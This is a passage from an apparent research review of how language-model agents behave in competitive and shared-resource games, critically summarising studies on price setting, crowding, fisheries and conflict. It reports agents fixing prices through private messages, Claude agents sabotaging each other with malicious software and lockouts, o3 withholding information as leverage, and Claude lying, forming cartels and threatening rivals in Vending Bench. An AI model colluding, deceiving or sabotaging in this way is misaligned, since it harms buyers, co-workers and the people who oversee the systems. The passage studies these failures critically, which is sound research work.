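| Task | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, competitive debate | Over-competition, ordinary debate | Over-competition, competitive debate |
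|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The damage was greatest where there was no correct answer to settle the contest. Only one agent could win, so the debaters had nothing to gain together by holding back, and their boasting hurt whoever wanted a good answer. Adding a neutral judge who commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the over-competition score in all three tasks, but it also cut the share of correct answers to the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

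These results may reflect the prompt more than competition. A threat of removal encourages a model to play a desperate character, much as the personas did in the AI race. A prompt that offered the winner a small bonus, without mentioning survival, would be closer to the pressure companies normally face.

### Sellers that don't undercut

Language model agents competing on price have often kept prices high instead of undercutting each other, when theory allows prices to fall. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the worry that automated sellers will keep prices high to research on automatic pricing in the late 1990s. By 2016 researchers had found many sellers on Amazon using automatic pricing programs, and in 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn to charge high prices without communicating.

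In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The products differed slightly, so undercutting didn't capture every customer and the one-shot equilibrium price was above cost. Under their demand formula, with a cost of 1, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

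Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, and the agents charged more than the equilibrium price under both. The prompt that stressed profit brought them close to monopoly profits. The prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales led to lower prices, although agents given the first prompt also stated this when asked.

To find out why the agents held back from undercutting, Fish and colleagues stopped games near the start and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's prices then rose substantially. This experiment is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that the text changed the prices. But avoiding price wars can't be the whole explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them.

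Those games date from December 2023 and January 2024, but later work has repeated the main result. Fish and colleagues report that it also holds for GPT-5.2. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and told the agents how far ahead to look. Two patient sellers charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged close to it, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

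The price was 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 per cent above with four and 3 per cent above with five. The fall from three to five fits the rule that more sellers need more patience, but the rise from two to three doesn't. Differences between sellers also weakened the effect. The increase was 10 per cent when only one of two sellers was patient, and 7 per cent when one had less data about the market. But a large and a small version of the same model still charged 21 per cent more, and the small one followed the large one's lead.

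Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used Bertrand's original game, in which the cheapest seller makes every sale. Most pairs of ordinary learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language models kept prices high against copies of themselves if they set one price per round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. When they read only a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, their prices drifted towards cost. A company could therefore change the outcome through its software without changing the model or the market.

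Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that each paid a wholesale price of 10. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a private channel, the agents matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny.

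Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The first clearly is, but the second is less certain. Sellers with the same costs would also charge identical prices if they had competed all the way down to 10, and identical agents may simply make the same choice at the same time. The price level would show whether the sellers colluded, but Anthropic gives neither the prices nor the number of games.

People also avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with stronger reasoning skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with weaker skills undercut more often and earned less. A model that does not undercut may therefore be behaving like a competent manager.

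### What buyers lose

In the example with three sellers, all 200 customers buy at a price of 10. On average, they pay 10 less than the most they would have paid, a total gain of 2,000. At a price of 20, only 100 buy and their total gain is 500. The sellers earn 1,000 more, but the customers lose 1,500. The other 500 is lost because half the customers go without a product for which they would have paid more than it cost to supply. An experimenter who scored the sellers only on how well they cooperated would miss this loss.

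Whether competition serves buyers depends largely on what they can see. Buyers can easily compare prices, so a seller who wants to win on price has to offer a better deal. But buyers can't easily tell whether a watch case is really silicone or whether a company skipped a safety test, so a seller can gain an advantage by giving them less than they think they are getting.

If managers at rival American companies had exchanged the messages that Anthropic's agents did, they could have gone to prison for price fixing. But companies that keep prices high only by observing their rivals generally break no law, because American courts require evidence of an agreement.

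## Crowding and conflict over shared resources

In a price war, customers gain at least as much as the sellers lose. When agents crowd a shared resource, such as a network or a fishery, much of the loss benefits nobody.

### More requests, less work

Suppose ten agents send job requests to one channel. The channel takes 1 millisecond to read each request and another 10 milliseconds to run each job it accepts. It accepts requests at random, so an agent that sends a fifth of the requests gets about a fifth of the jobs.

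If each agent sends 10 requests a second, reading them takes 100 milliseconds. The other 900 milliseconds are enough for 90 jobs, or 9 per agent. An agent that sends 20 requests instead gets about 16 jobs, and the other nine get about 8 each. They have the same reason to send more, and the channel does less work as they do:

| Requests per agent per second | Time left for jobs (milliseconds) | Jobs per agent per second |
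|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 9 |
| 20 | 800 | 8 |
| 50 | 500 | 5 |
| 90 | 100 | 1 |

The agents stop adding requests at 90 each, where a larger share of the jobs no longer makes up for the slower channel. More agents make the problem worse, because each one bears a smaller part of the delay it causes. In equilibrium, n agents leave only 1/n of the channel's time for work. Two agents would still complete 25 jobs each.

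*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. An agent that uses fewer credits just leaves more for the others.

Anthropic's report on its price-fixing experiment also describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

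Anthropic attributes the flooding to conformity, since copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But the ten agents flood the channel out of self-interest, and would do so even if each ran on a different model. Anthropic reports no version of the example with mixed models or with people, so the effect of using copies of one model is unknown. It also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood.

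### Guessing whether there will be room

Sometimes an agent decides only whether to use a resource or stay away. The standard example is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. As *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) explains, people want to go to a bar in Santa Fe but don't enjoy it when it is crowded, and each decides independently. If they all expect the bar to be empty, they all go and it is crowded, so a forecast that everyone shares is self-defeating.

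Choosing at random avoids this problem. If four agents share a system with room for two, and each randomly asks for access half the time, demand averages two and the system overloads in 31.25 per cent of rounds. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares language models with this baseline. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, in 53.8 per cent.

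Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models read the same recent history and reach the same conclusion. If N agents each ask with probability p, and the choices of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large as it would be if they chose independently.

Correlation can't fully explain the larger models' result, however, because the agents also made requests too often. An overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds mean an average of at least 2.2 requests a round, which is more than the system could handle.

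The random baseline is also demanding. Agents scored a point if they asked when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Four self-interested players who all asked with the same probability would settle on about 65 per cent, which overloads the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it about as often.

The difference between large and small models is less certain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts, which had a large effect. When three agents shared a system with room for one, the overload rate was 25 per cent if all three were cautious and 89 per cent if all three were optimists.

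The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents in the four-player large-model runs in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. An overload rate of 72.5 per cent would mean that those 20 agents took part in overloads in more than 54 per cent of rounds on average.

### When more sophisticated agents do better

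*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines how scarcity changes the result. Seven agents using very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), competed for a resource with room for one to six of them.

In each round, a model read a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability q that there would be room. The agent then asked for access with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, one with p = 0 does the opposite, and one with p = 0.5 ignores it and asks for access half the time.

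Johnson compared five populations:

- Identical agents that asked at random.
- Identical agents that learned, by adjusting p as they played.
- Agents with different models that did not learn.
- Agents with different models that learned.
- Agents with different models that learned and formed groups with others of similar disposition.

The results changed when the resource had room for about half the agents. With less room, the random agents caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners caused the most. With room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, learners that used different models almost never overloaded it.

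Forming groups reduced overload when there was room for fewer than half the agents and increased it when there was room for more than half. In a larger version with 15 agents, the overload rate fell by 11.9 percentage points with room for 6 and rose by 8.9 points with room for 10.

Johnson attributes this to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If there is room for two, a group of three asking together overloads the resource by itself, but without groups even more agents might ask at once. If there is room for five, a group of three fits easily.

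Johnson recommends identical, cheap software when a resource is scarce. However, the experimenter programs the random agents to request the resource with a probability equal to the ratio of capacity to population, while the other agents don't know the capacity or how many rivals they have. Cheap software would do as well as the random agents only if somebody had already worked out the right request rate.

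Johnson also finds that some agents "profit" when the resource is scarcest, but staying away from an overloaded resource counts as a win. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84 per cent of the time in the version with groups. The resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, so nearly all of these wins must have come from staying away, and the agents rarely got the resource.

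Johnson argues that devices that run AI without an internet connection, such as cars at a junction, would actually use models this small, and gives their typical size as 1 to 4 gigabytes. But the largest model in the experiment takes up only about 0.8 gigabytes. More importantly, the models weren't given the rules or the payoffs, so the experiment tests how well they continue a list of numbers. Johnson cites the study with Mori as evidence that larger models fail too, but that study didn't vary learning or group formation, so it can't show whether the halfway point applies to larger models.

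### A lake that can run out

A crowded channel clears as soon as the agents stop sending requests, but an overfished fishery may not recover, because the fish that fleets catch can't breed.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of this problem. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

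The five agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. Once the stock has fallen well below 100 tons, each extra ton an agent leaves in the lake becomes two tons the next month. If all five share those two tons equally, the agent gets back 0.4 tons for the ton it gave up. If all five leave an extra ton, each gets back 2 tons. As in the two firms' game, an agent that holds back alone loses, even though all of them would gain by holding back together.

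GPT-4o did best among the models of that time, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Most of the other models never managed it. Without the monthly discussions, the better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

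Much of the failure may have come from poor arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Agents survived four months longer on average with an added sentence telling them what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues link this to the moral question "what if everybody does that?", but the added sentence also contained the exact sustainable limit.

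Newer models have done better when fish are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the same lake but required each agent to catch at least 7 tons a round to survive, unless it had savings. The table shows the percentage of each model's five runs that lasted all 12 rounds when agents could not make binding rules.

| Model | Nobody starved | At least one agent survived |
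|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round and emptied the lake in two or three rounds. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but on average more than three of the five starved while the lake stayed healthy. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took about 7 tons each and left the rest.

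That habit failed in a version where the lake's capacity fell to 65 tons, because the agents had to save fish from the early rounds to get through the later ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents kept taking about 35 tons between them and ran out in round eight of every run. Across all eight models, only 5 per cent of runs ended without anyone starving.

In the harshest version, the lake could supply only 28 tons a round to agents who needed 35, so it could not feed all five even with perfect restraint. Rehm let some groups write and vote on rules, and many agents proposed expelling members to save the rest. Across the three versions of the lake, however, the groups passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named someone to be removed.

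Depletion is sometimes avoidable even when a resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model shared an electricity reserve that renewed itself. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it, but they could ask for less by switching off some of their equipment.

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could renew at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, and all drained it when it could renew less. In the scarcest version, their needs were 1.2 times the maximum the reserve could renew. Their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that maximum, so as a group they hardly cut back.

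Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested players would do in the same game. Players who valued each round's service 5 per cent less than the previous round's would preserve the reserve, while players who valued it 10 per cent less would drain it in both scarce versions. The game therefore does not force players to deplete the reserve, but impatience can lead them to do so.

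The agents behaved like the impatient players, although the experiment doesn't show that impatience was the reason. The calculation assumes that running short is twice as bad as switching equipment off, and the agents never received that figure. They also couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken, so they couldn't agree on limits or retaliate against a particular agent.

### When one agent can kill another

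In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple programs forage on a grid. The agents used energy as they moved and died when it ran out. They could look for more, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt gave them no goal.

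In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the grid had no other energy source. Staying still used 1 unit a step, so killing the other agent could extend an agent's life by up to 20 steps. In some trials, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. The table shows how often agents attacked, in per cent.

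| Model | Standard prompt | With the sentence about a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 |
| Five other models | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. Two other explanations are at least as plausible. GPT-4o may have been continuing a survival story in the usual way, and the word "game" may have suggested a friendlier story. It may also have been following the standard prompt, which told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for energy. Attacking was the only way left to get energy, except as a gift.

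All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per prompt. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one, and a gap at least that wide would arise about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. The paper's text reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's attacks disappeared only under the standard prompt, which contradicts the paper's table.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials with the standard prompt. These models are now old, but the differences between them are a reason to doubt that training on human writing gives every model the same instinct.

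### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also fight over a system that has room for all of them if their instructions conflict. Anthropic tested this after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and only one version could be in use at a time. The agents didn't know at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours.

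All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' with increasingly aggressive methods, including malicious software, lockouts and programs disguised as another agent's.

Each agent was only following its instructions, but the conflict grew like a security dilemma between states. When one agent installed its own version, it removed another's. The agent whose work had disappeared read this as hostility, restored its version and added defences against the next change. Those defences looked like another attack to the other agents.

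Unlike two peaceful states, the three agents had incompatible goals. Understanding each other's motives could stop the sabotage, but the agents still could not all finish their tasks. At least two had to give way or ask a person to decide.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the results into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access.
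- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most of those with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours. Mythos 5, the most successful model, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes.

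That figure doesn't show that in some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. A person whose system went through this might care about the lockout as much as the truce. In one episode, Mythos Preview considered a lockout, noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

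In many of the peaceful episodes, agents left written apologies, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which of the three languages ran fastest, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agent working in Rust still looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust.

Anthropic suggests two causes. The first is a failure to consider what the others are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly made this mistake and kept escalating. The second is autonomy, because an agent that can overcome obstacles without help may treat a colleague as another obstacle instead of stopping to ask. Anthropic adds that more capable models can use force faster, so greater skill doesn't by itself make them more cooperative.

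More broadly, Anthropic argues that models have learned about norms and reputation from human writing but don't reliably act on that knowledge. People have institutions that reward good conduct, while these agents had no reputation to lose and nobody to appeal to. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the instructions, which gave each agent a task but no guidance about conflicts. Anthropic also didn't test human teams for comparison. Three engineers with the same instructions might also have fought, though they would probably have asked their manager much sooner.

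## Which failures are specific to AI agents

A failure such as the sabotage among Anthropic's three agents is AI-specific if it appears with AI agents but not with people, or with simple self-interested players, in the same game. To test for one, an experimenter would give the same game to people, to simple programs that only maximise their payoffs, and to language models, and would describe it in more than one way. The results would point to different causes:

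- If the simple programs fail too, the payoffs are enough to explain the failure.
- If people fail but the simple programs don't, the cause is something the payoffs leave out, such as spite or bad arithmetic. A model may have learned it from human writing.
- If only the language models fail, and they do so under every wording, the failure is AI-specific.
- If the failure comes and goes with the wording, it depends on the prompt.

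The next table applies this test to some of the main experiments. A calculated equilibrium counts as a simple program because it gives the choices such a program would make.

| Experiment | People | Simple programs | Language models | Several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI race, *Humans Are More Diverse* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Networked prisoner's dilemma, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
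| Crisis near Taiwan, Lamparth and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Dollar auction, Ferraz and Houf | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Price setting, Fish and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scarce resource, Johnson | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Attack or do nothing, Chupilkin | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear crises, Payne | No | No | Yes | No |
| Incompatible instructions, Anthropic | No | No | Yes | No |

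Johnson's random agents and Ferraz and Houf's trained networks count only partly because neither maximised its payoff. The AI race is the most complete comparison in the table, although the researchers tried neutral labels on only one small model. It shows no failure common to AI agents, since the human rate of Unsafe choices was in the middle of the models' rates.

### When the game is enough

Some failures, such as the flooding of a job queue, need no further explanation because simple self-interested players would produce them too.

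The closest thing to a full test of the game's influence is a study by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner, summarised in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). The study compared how people and Q-learning programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end. These programs start without a strategy and learn from their payoffs which moves to repeat. The researchers varied the chance of another round and the reward for cooperating, and these changes affected cooperation among both people and programs. The programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

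An earlier version of the study, from 2023, also had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents play the game. They cooperated at high rates, largely regardless of the reward or the chance of another round. This weak response to incentives looks specific to AI, since people and simple programs both responded to them, but it led to more cooperation rather than a race. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and the newer Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour sharply when the risk changed in the AI race.

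### When people defect first

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. If both players cooperated in a round, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted five rounds on average.

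GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches and then played roughly like tit for tat. When cooperation broke down, the human player had almost always defected first. Without chat, people cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. Against a strict tit-for-tat player, always cooperating earns an expected 150 points a match, while always defecting earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The people who kept defecting therefore probably scored lower than they would have by cooperating.

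In a version with chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 85 per cent of rounds and with each other in about 77 per cent. Their most common strategy was tit for tat with other people and unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2.

Here, GPT-5.2 was more restrained than people but punished defection for longer. It showed far less restraint under a deadline in Payne's nuclear crises.

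### Learning from human writing

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own behaviour, recommend better behaviour and explain game theory. When a model fails in a game the way people do, the failure could come from the pressures of the game or from the model repeating what people have written about such situations.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Po Han Teo proposes one way to distinguish models from people. He treats a person's choice as the answer from standard theory plus a correction that arises because people can't do the full calculation. A model has been trained on the solutions to famous games, so it can give the standard answer without calculating it. On this view, models should stay close to theory in famous games and make mistakes that differ from people's in unfamiliar ones.

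Teo's own review contains evidence against the first prediction. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma the standard answer is to defect, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Advice about being kind may have influenced the model more than textbooks did. Teo suggests rewording games to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which would help show whether it recalled its answer or calculated it.

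Henrique Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated an earlier human experiment on the networked prisoner's dilemma, with language models as the players. Each player chose one move to play against all its neighbours. It earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, and 10 from each cooperating neighbour if it defected. The prompts called the moves GREEN and BROWN so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

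Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from their nine models for the main comparison because its mean cooperation rate was closest to the human one, so a close match in means is less impressive. The table gives the mean cooperation rate in per cent, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
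| Uneven network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Llama 4's players varied less than people did in all four networks, although the gap was small in one. They also followed different rules. On the grid with fixed neighbours, players that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people.

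The researchers then replaced a fifth of the players with programs that chose at random, which brought the spread closer to the human one in some networks. But the players' responses to their neighbours still didn't match those of humans. A policy that works on people because they reciprocate could therefore fail on these agents, even if both groups cooperate equally often at the start.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, a small project by two high-school students, also found that none of five open models matched the human cooperation rate over 100 rounds.

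### Later training

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and complete tasks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared some Llama models with versions that other developers had edited to weaken the effects of this training. The edited versions cooperated at different rates than the originals in the same game, so later training probably affects cooperation. But such edits can also damage a model in other ways.

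*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a more direct example. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds after Anthropic had trained it to run businesses and resist hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

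The rules of the test can't explain a change that followed the training. But Anderson gives no rates, and a new model usually differs from the last one in many ways. People in the same contest might have formed cartels too.

Different models also give different advice on the same dilemma. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while negotiating with a rival. Grok 4.1 Fast suggested speeding up and Claude Opus 4.5 suggested limits. The payoffs and the prompt were the same, so the difference came from the models, either from the text they learned from or from their later training.

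### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt can also mislead the researcher about which game the model is playing. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length with a known limit of 15 rounds. Backward induction from the limit predicts defection in every round, but the models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15.

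The prompts never told the models about the limit on the game's length, and without a known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium. The researchers first interpreted the models' cooperation as a clear departure from self-interest, but they corrected this and no longer treat it as a departure from the theory of games with a known end.

The opposite problem arises in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where an alarming choice is also the best move. Two invented countries compete over a resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. Nine models read the same nine rounds of escalation and choose the nuclear-armed country's final move. Launching a nuclear strike destroys the rival, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game.

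A simple payoff-maximising program would launch every time, so a launch does not indicate an AI-specific failure. If a model does not launch, something other than the payoffs must explain it. The researchers changed only the language of the prompt, and the paper's full title recommends Japanese for avoiding a launch.

The description of the task also affected whether the models took part. When the researchers asked directly about using nuclear weapons, several models refused to answer, especially Claude Sonnet. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game.

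### Failing when help is free

A model can also do badly because it fails to track the state of the game, as Qwen did when it didn't update the positions in the AI race. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates this kind of failure from unwillingness to cooperate, in a game whose payoffs involve no competition.

Ten copies of a model each start with different pieces of information and have two tasks to complete. Each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, since it keeps a copy. All the agents are prompted to maximise the group's total revenue.

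A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with this program. They also ran versions in which the system automatically made all the requests or answered them all. The table shows the results for six of the models, as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | System makes requests | System answers requests |
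|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 could play the game, since it did almost perfectly when the system answered its requests. But it did very badly when it only had to send what others asked for and submit its own tasks. About 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 contained nothing like this.

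Yadav and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini withheld information, but the evidence is weaker. In normal play, o3-mini answered about 95 per cent of requests. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum when the system started making the requests, a change that should have raised the output of an agent willing to share. But the much larger number of requests may have confused it.

o3 had nothing to gain by holding back a piece, so competition can't explain its failure the way it explains defection in a prisoner's dilemma. But the agents could see a board showing how much each had earned, which may have suggested a contest. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board, along with system messages and the agents' earlier notes, o3's output rose by 22 per cent and GPT-5-mini's by 49 per cent, but Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent.

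Paying o3 for each piece it sent, at a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled its output. This is consistent with o3 being able to help but tending not to when it gained nothing by helping.

The experiment includes a simple program for comparison but no people. The comparison with the program rules out the payoffs as the cause of the failure, but the failure may not be specific to AI. Employees sometimes hoard information too, and o3 may have learned to bargain from human writing.

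The paper's title also slightly overstates the finding. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance in the game (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a link. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

### Many copies of one model

Ten copies of a model may behave more like one decision-maker than like ten human employees. If ten independent players each defect with probability 0.1, all ten defect in the same round with probability 0.1¹⁰, or about once in ten billion rounds. Ten perfect copies, which always make the same choice, would all defect about once in ten rounds with the same individual probability. Both groups average one defection per round, so measuring only the average would not reveal the difference.

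Copies of a model can all defect at once without communicating. This happens if one situation in ten leads the model to defect and all the copies face that situation together. If each copy made its own random choice instead, the copies would behave like independent players.

Even a slight correlation can matter. If the ten players make a single shared choice in one round out of 100 and choose independently in the rest, they all defect about once in 1,000 rounds.

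Correlation can also make a group safer. If each player defects 10 per cent of the time, ten independent players all cooperate in 35 per cent of rounds, while ten perfect copies do so in 90 per cent. In a game like Chupilkin's, where a single attack starts a war, copies would avoid war more often than independent players who were just as aggressive on average. But independent players are safer on a shared network that can cope with one or two greedy users but not with ten.

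Anthropic reports an example of the harmful kind from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their total rewards. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say whether the agents knew when the game would end. If they did, any group of self-interested players might have defected together in the last round.

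Anthropic's other examples are better evidence because the agents had nothing to gain by matching. In one project, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Thirty human programmers working independently would be very unlikely to do that. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to create something impressive, over half of them chose one of two kinds of program.

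Copies don't always agree, however, as the one-sided attacks in Chupilkin's games showed.

### How group size changes the result

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when copies of an LLM influence one another. In each round of a naming game, two agents drawn at random from a larger group each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and the game continues until nearly all agents use the same word.

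They tested 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Running thousands of agents would have been too expensive, so they first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then used those probabilities to simulate large groups, and checked the method against direct runs of the models.

The groups changed the models' individual preferences in three ways:

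- **Amplification:** a slight preference in single agents became a strong one in the group.
- **Creation:** agents with no preference formed a group that favoured one word.
- **Reversal:** the group settled on the word that single agents liked less.

A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With the pair "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

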